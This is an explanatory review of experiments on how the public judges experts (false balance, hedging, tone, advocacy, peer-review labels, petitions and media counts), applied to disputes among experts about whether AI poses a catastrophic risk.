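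People who judge experts this way will usually conclude that the experts agree with them. Suppose ten equally qualified specialists are split five to five. A reader who accepts four of the five who share her view as real experts, but only one of the five who don't, will find that 80% of experts are on her side. Her neighbour, who has the opposite values and the same habit, will find 80% on his, and both can sincerely claim to be following the science.

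A very lopsided split is harder to miss. If 90 out of 100 specialists disagree with her, the same habit leads her to accept 18 of them and 8 of the 10 who agree, so 69% of the specialists she accepts still disagree with her. But she would have to hear from all 100 to see this. Most people hear from two or three in a news story, and they can easily dismiss one professor who disagrees with them.

It is sometimes rational to judge the same CV differently depending on what the scientist concludes. Suppose a reader thinks a scientist with a given CV has an 80% chance of being reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, and is otherwise right half the time. She is also 90% sure that some claim is false. By Bayes' rule, her estimate that he is reliable should fall to 59% if he asserts the claim and rise to 87% if he denies it.

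Whether she is right to mark the scientist down depends on where her 90% came from. If it came from evidence, she is right. If she picked it up from people like herself, she is using her group's opinion to screen out anyone who could correct it. The finding of Kahan and colleagues is compatible with either explanation, and also with Levy's suggestion that people take shared values as a sign of goodwill. On any of these accounts, credentials are much less useful as a marker once people have taken sides on a question. They can still settle a dispute for a reader who doesn't mind who wins, but the worry is about readers like her, who do mind.

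AI may be less politically divisive than climate. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports a study in which political ideology explained only 2 to 7% of the variation in Americans' views of AI, compared with 31% for climate science. Americans still rated AI scientists lower, at 2.26 on a five-point scale in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, against 2.99 for climate scientists. If the weaker link to ideology holds, Republicans and Democrats should disagree less about whether Hinton or LeCun counts as an expert than about whether a climatologist does. But people also have reasons other than party to favor Hinton over LeCun or the reverse, such as fearing they will lose their job to a chatbot or having just built a business on one.

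### One expert from each side

False balance is reporting that gives two sides equal room even though one has much more expert support or evidence. One remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts support each, which researchers call a weight-of-evidence statement. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers properly use these counts when given them.

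In his first three studies, Koehler showed Americans a table of critics' positive, mixed and negative reviews for each of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and had given the other five a mixed reception. Participants estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Some also saw a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative one, and Koehler told them he had chosen the lines this way. Their estimates for the two groups of films differed less than those of participants who saw only the table (d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59).

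The effect was largest in the third study, where participants had to rate each quotation and so had to read it. They gave the good films an average of 84 out of 100, while people who saw only the table gave them 89. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. Koehler suggests the effect could be stronger in real news, where quotations tend to get more attention than background statistics.

His fourth study used a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each of the 393 people in the analysis read one of four statements and the percentages of the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two statements. For instance, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on fuel economy. The panel was split on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would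 make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work.

Adding one comment from each side made the near-unanimous panels seem less united and made little difference to the split ones. People who read the comments on the near-unanimous questions were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were modest, but they appeared even though everyone had the exact percentages on the same screen. The order of the comments also affected answers to the policy question, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the expert who agreed with the statement came first and 2.87 when the opponent came first.

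Koehler offers several explanations without choosing between them. One is that people are bad at allowing for how an example was selected. In an older experiment, participants who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even after learning that he was unusually cruel. Another is that people faced with two options tend to split their judgments evenly between them. Seeing experts disagree may also make readers less sure of everything.

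The results on remedies are mixed but fairly encouraging. The psychologists Imundo and Rapp found that balanced reporting on climate change can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, whatever the source of the contrarian view. Readers gave that view less weight when they were told that experts broadly agree, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (2022). Other experiments that Koehler reviews also found that such statements help, though a vague one, such as a remark that the critic belongs to a minority, didn't completely remove the distortion. In a study of the supposed link between vaccines and autism, numerical statements worked better beside a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view.

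The source made no difference in the climate study and the critic's field did in the Adelaide experiments, but both results can be right. A critic from the wrong field may do slightly less damage than one from the right field but still do a lot, and effects of 0.14 to 0.39 are easy to miss. Outside the laboratory, readers often have no chance to notice that a critic is from the wrong field. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, report that the public puts agreement among climate scientists at 57 to 67%, when it is about 97%. They suggest that one reason is the prominence of dissenters who seem to have relevant expertise but rarely do.

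All of these remedies depend on knowing how opinion is distributed. A journalist can look that up for vaccines, but for AI catastrophe the answer depends on whom she counts. If specialists are divided, Koehler's split panels are the closer comparison, and quoting one alarmed and one dismissive expert shouldn't mislead readers much about the amount of agreement. The two quotations would still leave out people who haven't made up their minds. When the economists considered whether automation was a central reason for stagnant wages, 35% were uncertain.

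### Changing the speaker in a warning about AI

The most direct test would give all readers the same warning of AI catastrophe, but attribute it to an academic for some and to a company employee, a company head or a campaigner for others. Published results from such an experiment are hard to find, though a few studies come close.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker, but on a different subject, AI's effect on the environment. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the others read a message from either a scientist or a news outlet saying that AI would help or harm the environment. Participants then rated AI's effect from -100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The favourable message raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came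 from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The unfavourable message lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet.

The speaker made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI. With a 5% threshold for significance, about one test in twenty will come out positive by chance even if the speaker has no effect, so this result is probably a fluke. But the experiment was a weak test of whether the speaker matters, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so the message relied on scientists in both cases, and neither speaker had an obvious stake or an opponent. The experiment therefore does not show that people will treat a warning from a professor and one from a chief executive alike.

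The unfavourable message was only about energy use, but it also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. A message can evidently change opinions on topics it doesn't mention, so a study of speakers has to use the same wording for each one.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a closer match. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo that described a risk from AI. The source was a scientist, a government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet, a popular science influencer or an AI itself. Participants rated the post's credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI and in science. The description published with the data gives this design but no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment can reliably detect differences between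 two sources only if they are at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect of the critic's field on belief in Adelaide. It also includes AI companies only as a single type of source, so it can't show whether people respond differently to an anxious employee and a chief executive.

Other studies of AI warnings vary only the message, or vary the author and the message together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which 111 AI specialists read different texts, including one by Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. If Russell's readers became more worried than Aschenbrenner's,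 the difference could be due to the author's name or to his argument.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk by Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner on the subject, in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The shift is large, but the audience had chosen to come, most were already worried, and no other speaker gave the same talk to a similar audience for comparison.

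In the meantime, health and climate experiments are the natural substitute, but some of their results apply poorly to AI catastrophe warnings. The critic's field had the most consistent effect in the Adelaide experiments, but Hinton and LeCun work in the same field, so it could matter only when someone from another field, such as a physicist or a philosopher, joins in. In Adelaide, one scientist always reported a finding and another objected. With AI catastrophe, which of the two men is the critic depends on whether the story opens with Hinton's warning or LeCun's reassurance. The Adelaide participants had also never heard of the professors in the cuttings, whereas many readers already have an opinion of Hinton.

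Findings about vested interest are even harder to apply to AI warnings. In the weight-loss example, the direction of the pill-maker's bias is obvious. A company head who says that her own product could kill everyone might be trying to impress investors, or might be risking the loss of customers and inviting regulation. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who attributed such talk partly to fundraising, but the article also acknowledges that it could simply be honest. Experts who dismiss the warnings also have a stake in how they are received.

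Levy, following the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, makes a similar point about medicine. Accusations of conflicts of interest often don't help, because all sides have them. Opponents of vaccines can cite real scandals in which eminent doctors put their names to papers largely written by drug companies, and they count research grants as a conflict too. Readers therefore need to know how large a speaker's stake is and which way it might bias them, not just that it exists. An experiment could test this by telling some readers that alarm helps a company raise money and others that it brings regulation closer, then comparing how far each group believes the same warning.

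## Experiments on how experts speak: hedging, tone, advocacy and peer-review labels

Hinton estimated the chance of extinction but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His remark is an example of hedging, which means stating the limits or uncertainty of a claim. One listener may take it as honesty and another as an admission that he is guessing. When the risk researchers Johnson and Slovic gave people numerical ranges, some thought the ranges showed honesty and competence and others thought the opposite, according to van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

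Certainty is just as ambiguous, as Goldman's formula shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that informed specialists sound certain 80% of the time, specialists who are guessing 40% of the time, and cranks always. Sounding certain then doubles the odds that a speaker is informed rather than guessing, but cuts the odds that the speaker is informed rather than a crank by a fifth. If the question is so hard that informed specialists sound certain only 10% of the time, it cuts the odds of informed rather than crank to a tenth of what they were. Human extinction is surely a hard question, so a reader has some reason to be wary of anyone who calls it practically inevitable, and also of Ng's one in 10 million, which leaves almost no room for error.

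### Who states the doubts

Much of the research on hedging uses health news. In *Simplifying Science*, a dissertation that led to a 2008 journal article, Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates a news story about cancer research. The stories contained no uncertainty, a little or a lot, and attributed any doubts either to the scientists who did the research or to outsiders. One story was about whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* explains that the hedges were caveats, such as a warning that a small sample might make a result unreliable.

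The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story contained more uncertainty and the researchers themselves had admitted it. The students' ratings of expertise did not change.

The follow-up, *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, had a different result. Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues recruited 1,082 people in shopping malls and found that hedging had no effect on trust in the medical profession. That trust was higher, however, when outsiders voiced the doubts than when the researchers did. The two studies' results may be compatible, because trusting a profession is different from trusting the scientist in the story. Outside criticism might make the scientist look careless while reassuring readers that somebody is checking the research.

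In early April 2021, as Covid-19 vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States, Ratcliff (2024) had American adults read a news article about vaccine research with or without hedged claims. Those who read the hedged version trusted the scientists and the reporting less, and viewed vaccination less favourably. The size of these effects depended on readers' beliefs about knowledge and on how much they wanted to hear about uncertainty.

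Readers of the vaccine story had a decision to make, which may explain why they disliked the doubts that Jensen's students had welcomed. Hedging a claim that a vaccine works also makes the news more worrying, whereas hedging a claim that AI may kill people makes it less so. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites earlier work suggesting that admitting uncertainty about a threat can increase trust, and that people are more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. If the same holds for AI, Hinton should lose little trust by hedging, while LeCun may lose some by saying he isn't worried about extinction "at all". However, nobody in these studies was judging a statement about AI.

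### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether the form of a hedge matters. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only this figure. A second also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

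On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no hedge, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the drop with the verbal statement was statistically clear. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the report's writers, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left that trust unchanged.

Later experiments showed a broadly similar pattern. The table gives the pooled effects from the first four, as Cohen's d compared with a text that mentioned no uncertainty.

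| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | -0.15 | -0.55 |
| Trust in the source | -0.03 | -0.21 |

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is sensible to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. Trust in the source also fell slightly, which is harder to justify, since the writers had only been open about what they didn't know. People were poor at noticing how much uncertainty there was. Halving or doubling the range, or changing "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower", didn't clearly change how uncertain they thought the number was. They barely noticed the word "estimated" on its own.

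The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the hedges much as everyone else did. In the last experiment, about 1,500 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Those shown a range thought the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19) but trusted it, and the statisticians who produced it, as much as other readers did.

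A later project by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, included predictions, which are closer to warnings of AI catastrophe than unemployment figures are. The researchers first gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for the share of Covid-19 patients in their seventies who needed hospital care. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain figures for either current or predicted deaths. Ranges again did almost no harm to trust, even for predictions, but merely stating that a figure was uncertain could reduce trust in both the figure and its source. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary result: people who saw predicted Covid-19 deaths as a range had less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

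*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies risks from AI, concludes from the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a reasonable inference for numbers based on data. The hospital range, 10% to 34%, came from a peer-reviewed analysis of patients, while Hinton's earlier range for extinction, 10% to 20%, came from his own judgement. A reader who sees only the numbers may not notice the difference.

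"Nobody knows how to estimate it" is the kind of verbal statement that reduced trust the most in these experiments, yet it may be the more important thing for a listener to know. A crank could avoid this loss of trust by inventing a range. Numerical ranges therefore seem to help a speaker keep people's trust whether or not he has evidence for them.

### Insults and admitted mistakes

König and Jucks studied tone in scientific debates about health. Readers found a speaker more trustworthy, and the information more credible, when the speaker accused an opponent of "a series of methodological mistakes" than when the speaker called the mistakes "really dumb" in an otherwise identical criticism. *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), which Jucks co-wrote, similarly concludes that a heated style can make experts seem less trustworthy.

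Experts may gain trust by giving the other side's arguments as well as their own. Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2017), in *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?*, asked 150 university students to read a discussion between two experts about whether children should use computers. In one version each expert argued a single position, and in the other both gave arguments for and against. The students judged the experts who gave both sides to be more trustworthy.

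Based on this evidence, LeCun probably loses some uncommitted readers when he calls the head of Anthropic "deluded", and Kokotajlo probably does too when he insults White House advisers. Readers who already agree with them may react differently. Tone is a weak test of who is right, because a company can pay someone to be polite, and an exasperated expert may be tired of answering the same bad argument.

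Admitting a mistake is better evidence, because the speaker has something to lose by it. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) found across two studies with 702 participants that people trusted researchers more, and were more willing to engage with science, when the researchers criticised their own work and promised to reform it. In the second study, most of the difference came from researchers who did not criticise themselves, so refusing to admit a fault may lose more trust than admitting one gains. Trust also rose when researchers committed to reforms and fell when they rejected them.

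However, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme found in 2016 that readers saw an expert blogger who admitted a study's flaws as less expert, though they thought better of the blogger's integrity and goodwill. Johnson and Slovic reported the same divided reaction to numerical ranges.

Anderson praised the climate researchers who corrected their temperature reconstruction, and these experiments suggest that ordinary readers may share her view. In the AI dispute, the nearest equivalent is a failed prediction. An alarmed expert might have predicted a breakthrough by a certain year and been wrong, or a dismissive one might have listed tasks that machines would never do, several of which they later did. An expert who admits such a failure gives readers a better reason for trust than one who avoids discussing it.

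### From information to advocacy

Scientists who recommend policies often worry that people will stop seeing them as impartial. Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this happens in 2014 and published the results in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* American adults read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the team. The versions ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy.

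Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act and even make one specific recommendation without losing credibility among the 1,235 participants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that only his support for new nuclear power stations made people more suspicious of him. The choice of policy therefore mattered more than the act of recommending one. Some of the same researchers pursued this idea in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), an experiment that compared a scientist who gave only information with one who backed an uncontroversial solution and one who backed a controversial one.

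The nuclear result comes from one policy and one short post. People may have rated Wilson lower because they disliked nuclear power, or because they thought energy policy lay outside his field. The first explanation would fit Kahan and colleagues' finding that people rate an expert lower when he disagrees with them. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned scientists not to treat it as "a green light".

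For AI, the result suggests that an expert can call for action without losing much credibility if most people already accept that action. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll, found that American voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. An alarmed expert would then lose little credibility by asking for safeguards but more by demanding a ban. A dismissive expert who opposes all regulation should also lose credibility. This is an inference from two separate studies, since the climate experiment didn't mention AI and the poll's respondents didn't rate experts.

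Even if people penalise radical proposals, the penalty is a poor guide to who is right. Someone who believes that a more capable AI would kill everyone has good reason to ask for a worldwide halt. A reader who distrusts her because the demand is extreme is judging her claim about the danger by how much he dislikes her solution. He can reasonably ask whether her evidence supports the demand, but he has to examine that evidence to find out.

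### Whether readers notice peer review

Anderson tells readers to check whether a scientist publishes in refereed journals, but readers can use that check only if they know what peer review means. Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested this with preprints, which are papers made public before other specialists have vetted them. Across five studies in Germany and the United States, people found preprints as credible as refereed articles until the researchers explained peer review, after which they found preprints less credible. In the last study, a shortened explanation also worked, and Wingen and colleagues recommend adding it to preprints.

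Some readers in Ratcliff's vaccine experiment learned that the research came from a preprint that hadn't been peer reviewed, but this didn't affect how certain they thought the findings were. When asked what "preprint" meant in a news story, 75 per cent gave a definition that showed they didn't really understand it, according to Lab Manager's *People Don't Know What a Preprint Is. Here's Why That Matters*. Alice Fleerackers, a co-author, says in University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?* that even a brief definition "doesn't seem to move the needle".

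The explanations probably account for much of the difference. Wingen and colleagues explained how peer review works and why it matters, whereas Ratcliff's readers saw a brief note in an article about something else. News readers are more often in the same position as Ratcliff's readers. *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, 2025) reports in its abstract that some articles presented preprint findings with great certainty, while others stressed that the work was preliminary.

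If people learn to discount preprints, they will sometimes be wrong to. Wingen and colleagues acknowledge that peer review is slow and that reviewers can be biased, and Fleerackers says in infoDOCKET's *Preprints Often Make News. Many People Don't Know What They Are* that some preprints are arguably better than many journal articles. Most readers probably won't discount work on AI catastrophe for appearing as a preprint, company report or blog post. A critic who points out that a warning hasn't been peer reviewed may need to explain why that matters for the point to have any effect.

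### Tests of messages about AI

Researchers and campaigners tested many messages about AI in 2025 and 2026, but mostly to find out which dangers worry people. Published experiments that change only the certainty, the tone or the policy demand of an AI warning are hard to find.

Existential risk scored low in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The paper attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, but the test compared themes such as jobs and children, not confident and cautious versions of one warning. A March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab has the same limit, because its 3,467 British participants read about different AI harms and reported their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the trial and argues for mentioning something else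 first. A speaker could follow that advice while sounding either sure or doubtful.

Focus groups can show how people react to a whole argument. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a case for safety rules that begins with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in and only then reaches future catastrophe. Starting with events that people can check may make a forecast more believable. But focus groups are small, and the summary recommends the sequence as a whole, so it is unclear how much the order matters.

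One recent experiment does vary the wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers surveyed people before and after they read a packet of texts that either described AI systems in human terms or avoided such terms. Another group read a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks, which the researchers added to check that a single reading session could change views at all. Because this packet differs from the others in subject as well as in how alarming it is, it can't show how a more cautious account of the same risks would affect readers' views.

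Specialists may be harder to move than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI specialists, Russell's text on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) got the most favourable reception. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the rise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports results from the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues its case without hedging. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Certainty may impress newcomers and put specialists off, but the specialists may simply have heard the arguments before, and they were only some of the 89 attendees who completed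 both surveys.

Fear of seeming alarmist also affects who speaks at all. In ten studies with 5,342 people, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. That expectation is enough to keep people quiet, whether or not audiences would judge them so harshly. A specialist who has never mentioned AI catastrophe may think it impossible, or may think it 5% likely and not want to look foolish.

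## Counts of publications, signatures and press quotations

Counts of papers, signatures and press quotations leave out specialists who have said nothing publicly about AI catastrophe. Readers still use such counts to decide which side is the fringe. The best-known counts concern climate change, where the main scientific question is settled, so they also give some evidence on whether counts correctly identify the fringe.

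### Papers and citations

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, sorted 1,372 climate researchers into two groups. The convinced group accepted that human emissions had caused much of the warming of the past half-century. Its members had signed one of four public statements or helped write the 2007 climate science report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research. The unconvinced group had signed statements expressing doubt. The team counted each person's climate publications in Google Scholar and the citations of their four most-cited papers.

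The ranking included only the 908 people with at least 20 climate publications, of whom 93 were unconvinced, according to Scientific American's *Experto Crede*. The cut-off removed about 80% of the unconvinced. These figures imply that the unconvinced made up about a third of the original list and 10% of those who passed the cut-off. They made up 2.5% of the 200 most prolific researchers, and one was in the top 50. The real finding is the fall from each share to the next. The first share means little because it depends on which petitions the team happened to collect.

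Anderegg and colleagues classified researchers by the statements they had signed, so nobody had to interpret their papers. Only three people fell into both the convinced and sceptical groups, two of them by mistake. One was Gordon Swaters, a mathematician who withdrew his name from a sceptical letter as soon as he found it there. The decision to count every IPCC author as convinced was weaker. Of the 619 authors, 117 had signed a statement on the convinced side and one had signed a sceptical statement, so about 500 had signed neither. The team argued that anyone who rejected the report's main conclusions would probably have resigned, and got similar results when it counted only people who had signed a statement.

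The convinced group's statements also called for cuts in emissions. Gavin and Eric (2010), two climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate, thought the rankings were reasonable despite some probable confusion between people with similar names. But they pointed out that greater expertise on one side doesn't show that its policy is right.

The most common objection to publication counts is that they reward conformity. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers, 200 of whom dissent from the prevailing view, each submit ten papers. Referees accept half of the orthodox papers but only a quarter of the dissenting ones. About 62% of the orthodox researchers will then publish at least five papers, but only about 8% of the dissenters will. Someone who counts only researchers with at least five papers will conclude that about 3% of the field dissents, when the true figure is 20%.

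Anderegg and colleagues doubted that anything like this had happened in climate science, because rejected authors can try many other journals and Google Scholar covers some that welcome contrarian papers. Stephen Schneider, a co-author who had long edited a climate journal, told Scientific American that the charge was "a data-free assertion of conspiracy", since contrarians had produced no figures on how often journals rejected their papers. Contrarians could point to stolen emails about redefining "what peer-reviewed literature is" to keep certain papers out of the 2007 IPCC report, although the report did include those papers.

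Training is better evidence, because journal editors don't control it. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of a sample of publishing climate scientists. Nearly half of the others in the unconvinced sample specialised in geology. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second sample contained only people whom journals had already accepted. Still, it suggests that many contrarians published little on climate because they weren't climate scientists. The unconvinced group had also had more time to publish, since they received their doctorates in 1977 on average, ten years before the convinced group.

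In climate science, a long publication record seems to have been a valid marker of credibility, because most of the people who had one were on the side that the physical evidence supports.

A similar ranking would be much less useful for AI. Like Anderson's scale of expertise, it would put Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all near the top. Their citations come largely from work on neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, and don't show that any of the three can forecast what much more capable machines will do. Anderegg made a similar point when he told Scientific American that cardiologists don't prescribe chemotherapy. But it isn't clear who would be the equivalent of cancer specialists on AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but people who study forecasting, security or institutions also have relevant knowledge.

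Counting only people who publish on the danger itself wouldn't solve this. Some critics wanted Anderegg and colleagues to include only researchers who work on detecting warming and attributing it to a cause, and the team replied that this would leave almost no contrarians. Dismissive experts would probably also be scarce in a count of authors who write about AI catastrophe, but partly because few people devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary. The same kind of self-selection makes a survey of theologians a poor guide to whether God exists.

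### The Oregon Petition

A signature shows that someone agreed to a statement. To learn more from a list of signatures, a reader needs to know who could sign, what the organisers checked, what the statement said and how many people declined. The Oregon Petition, which climate contrarians often cite, is weak on all four points.

The biochemist Arthur Robinson and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, launched the Oregon Petition in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto agreement on cutting emissions. By October 2016 it claimed 31,487 signatures, according to Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* The organisers accepted anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field they considered appropriate, according to the petition's website, as quoted by Skeptical Science. By the organisers' own tally, 39 of the signatories were climatologists,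 or about one in 800, and 49% had degrees related to engineering (NCSE, *Misconception Monday Oregon Petition Edition*).

At a press briefing in 2008, Robinson said about a third of the signatories claimed to hold doctorates. But his group hadn't confirmed anyone's training or asked about their current work. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* noted that a signatory who had trained as a chemist might now be driving a taxi. Critics had already got the pop singer Geri Halliwell onto the list with the title "Dr", which showed how little the organisers checked.

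Snopes reports that Scientific American tried in 2001 to trace 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in climate science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of these was an active climate researcher and two others had relevant expertise. Six said they wouldn't sign it again, three didn't remember it, five never answered and one had died. The sample is small, but it covers the signatories whose opinions should have counted most, and fewer than half of those identified confirmed that they still agreed.

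The text said there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause "catastrophic heating". Someone who accepted that people were warming the planet but expected the warming to be mild could honestly sign it. The text also rejected the Kyoto agreement and said carbon dioxide benefited plants and animals, so a signature doesn't show which of these claims led someone to sign.

Many people also received a letter from Seitz and a review paper laid out to look like an article in the Academy's journal. The Academy stated that it had nothing to do with the petition. Some recipients may have thought they were endorsing an official position.

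Finally, the total doesn't show how many people saw the petition and ignored it. If five million Americans had a suitable degree, about 0.6% of them signed, and the rest could have held almost any mix of opinions.

Other lists have had similar defects. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which purported to refute the scientific consensus on climate, carried 105 names, but 12 of those people denied signing it, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. NCSE complains that a list of scientific dissenters from Darwinism is worded so vaguely that some people may have signed it without understanding its purpose.

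A list of signatures can still disprove a claim of unanimous agreement. The Science News reporter at Robinson's briefing didn't accept his account of the climate, but she conceded that the IPCC doesn't speak for every scientist. A single qualified dissenter would have established that as well as the list's 31,487 names did.

### Three lists about AI

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 2023 extinction statement. Its list of signatories separates AI scientists from other public figures, which makes it more informative than Robinson's. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Readers can easily check the best-known signatures, because those people have repeated the warning in public.

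The one-sentence statement gives no probability and recommends no policy, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign it. This breadth attracts signatures, but it makes it hard to infer from a signature how alarmed the signer is. The list is good evidence against the claim that only cranks take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of what most AI researchers think, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, may never have seen the statement, or may not sign statements at all.

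Signatures also go out of date. One researcher complained that Anderegg and colleagues had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992. AI has changed so much since 2023 that some signatories may now be more or less worried than when they signed.

The October 2025 statement calls for much more, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, invited the general public to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A high total on a list like this shows that a campaign reached many people, and the specialists' names have to be counted separately.

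Treating everyone who signed the statement as alarmed about extinction, and everyone else as dismissive, would misclassify people in both groups. An expert who fears extinction but thinks a ban is unworkable would refuse to sign. The statement also mentions economic and political worries, so someone who expects to lose a job to AI might sign without ever having thought about extinction.

The important fact about the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is that employees signed it. They may have seen unreleased systems and unpublished safety tests, so their agreement can carry information that a professor's doesn't. An organiser can also check fairly easily whether a signatory works where he says he does.

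The number who declined matters most here, because a workforce has a known size. Two hundred signatures would suggest something close to a majority view in a staff of 400, but would be only 2% of a staff of 10,000. Even then, a missing name is hard to interpret. Anderegg and colleagues noted that some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements, and some people refuse on principle. Employees who share the concerns raised in the letter may also not sign because they fear for their jobs. Others may sign because respected colleagues have, and by the reasoning in Goldman's formula, each of those signatures adds little evidence.

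### Whom journalists quote

Press coverage is the most visible of these markers and probably the easiest to misread. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 contrarians with 386 climate scientists. They searched for the names in about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change and about 200,000 research papers, and found that the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles than the scientists.

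That figure covers everything from national newspapers to personal blogs, and the contrarians included politicians and business people. Only 224 of them had published a paper in the research database. The table gives a narrower comparison, between those 224 and the 224 most-cited scientists.

| Articles that mention the group | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All media, all 386 in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 |
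| 30 mainstream outlets, all 386 | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| All media, 224 published researchers | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 published researchers | 1,619 | 2,235 |

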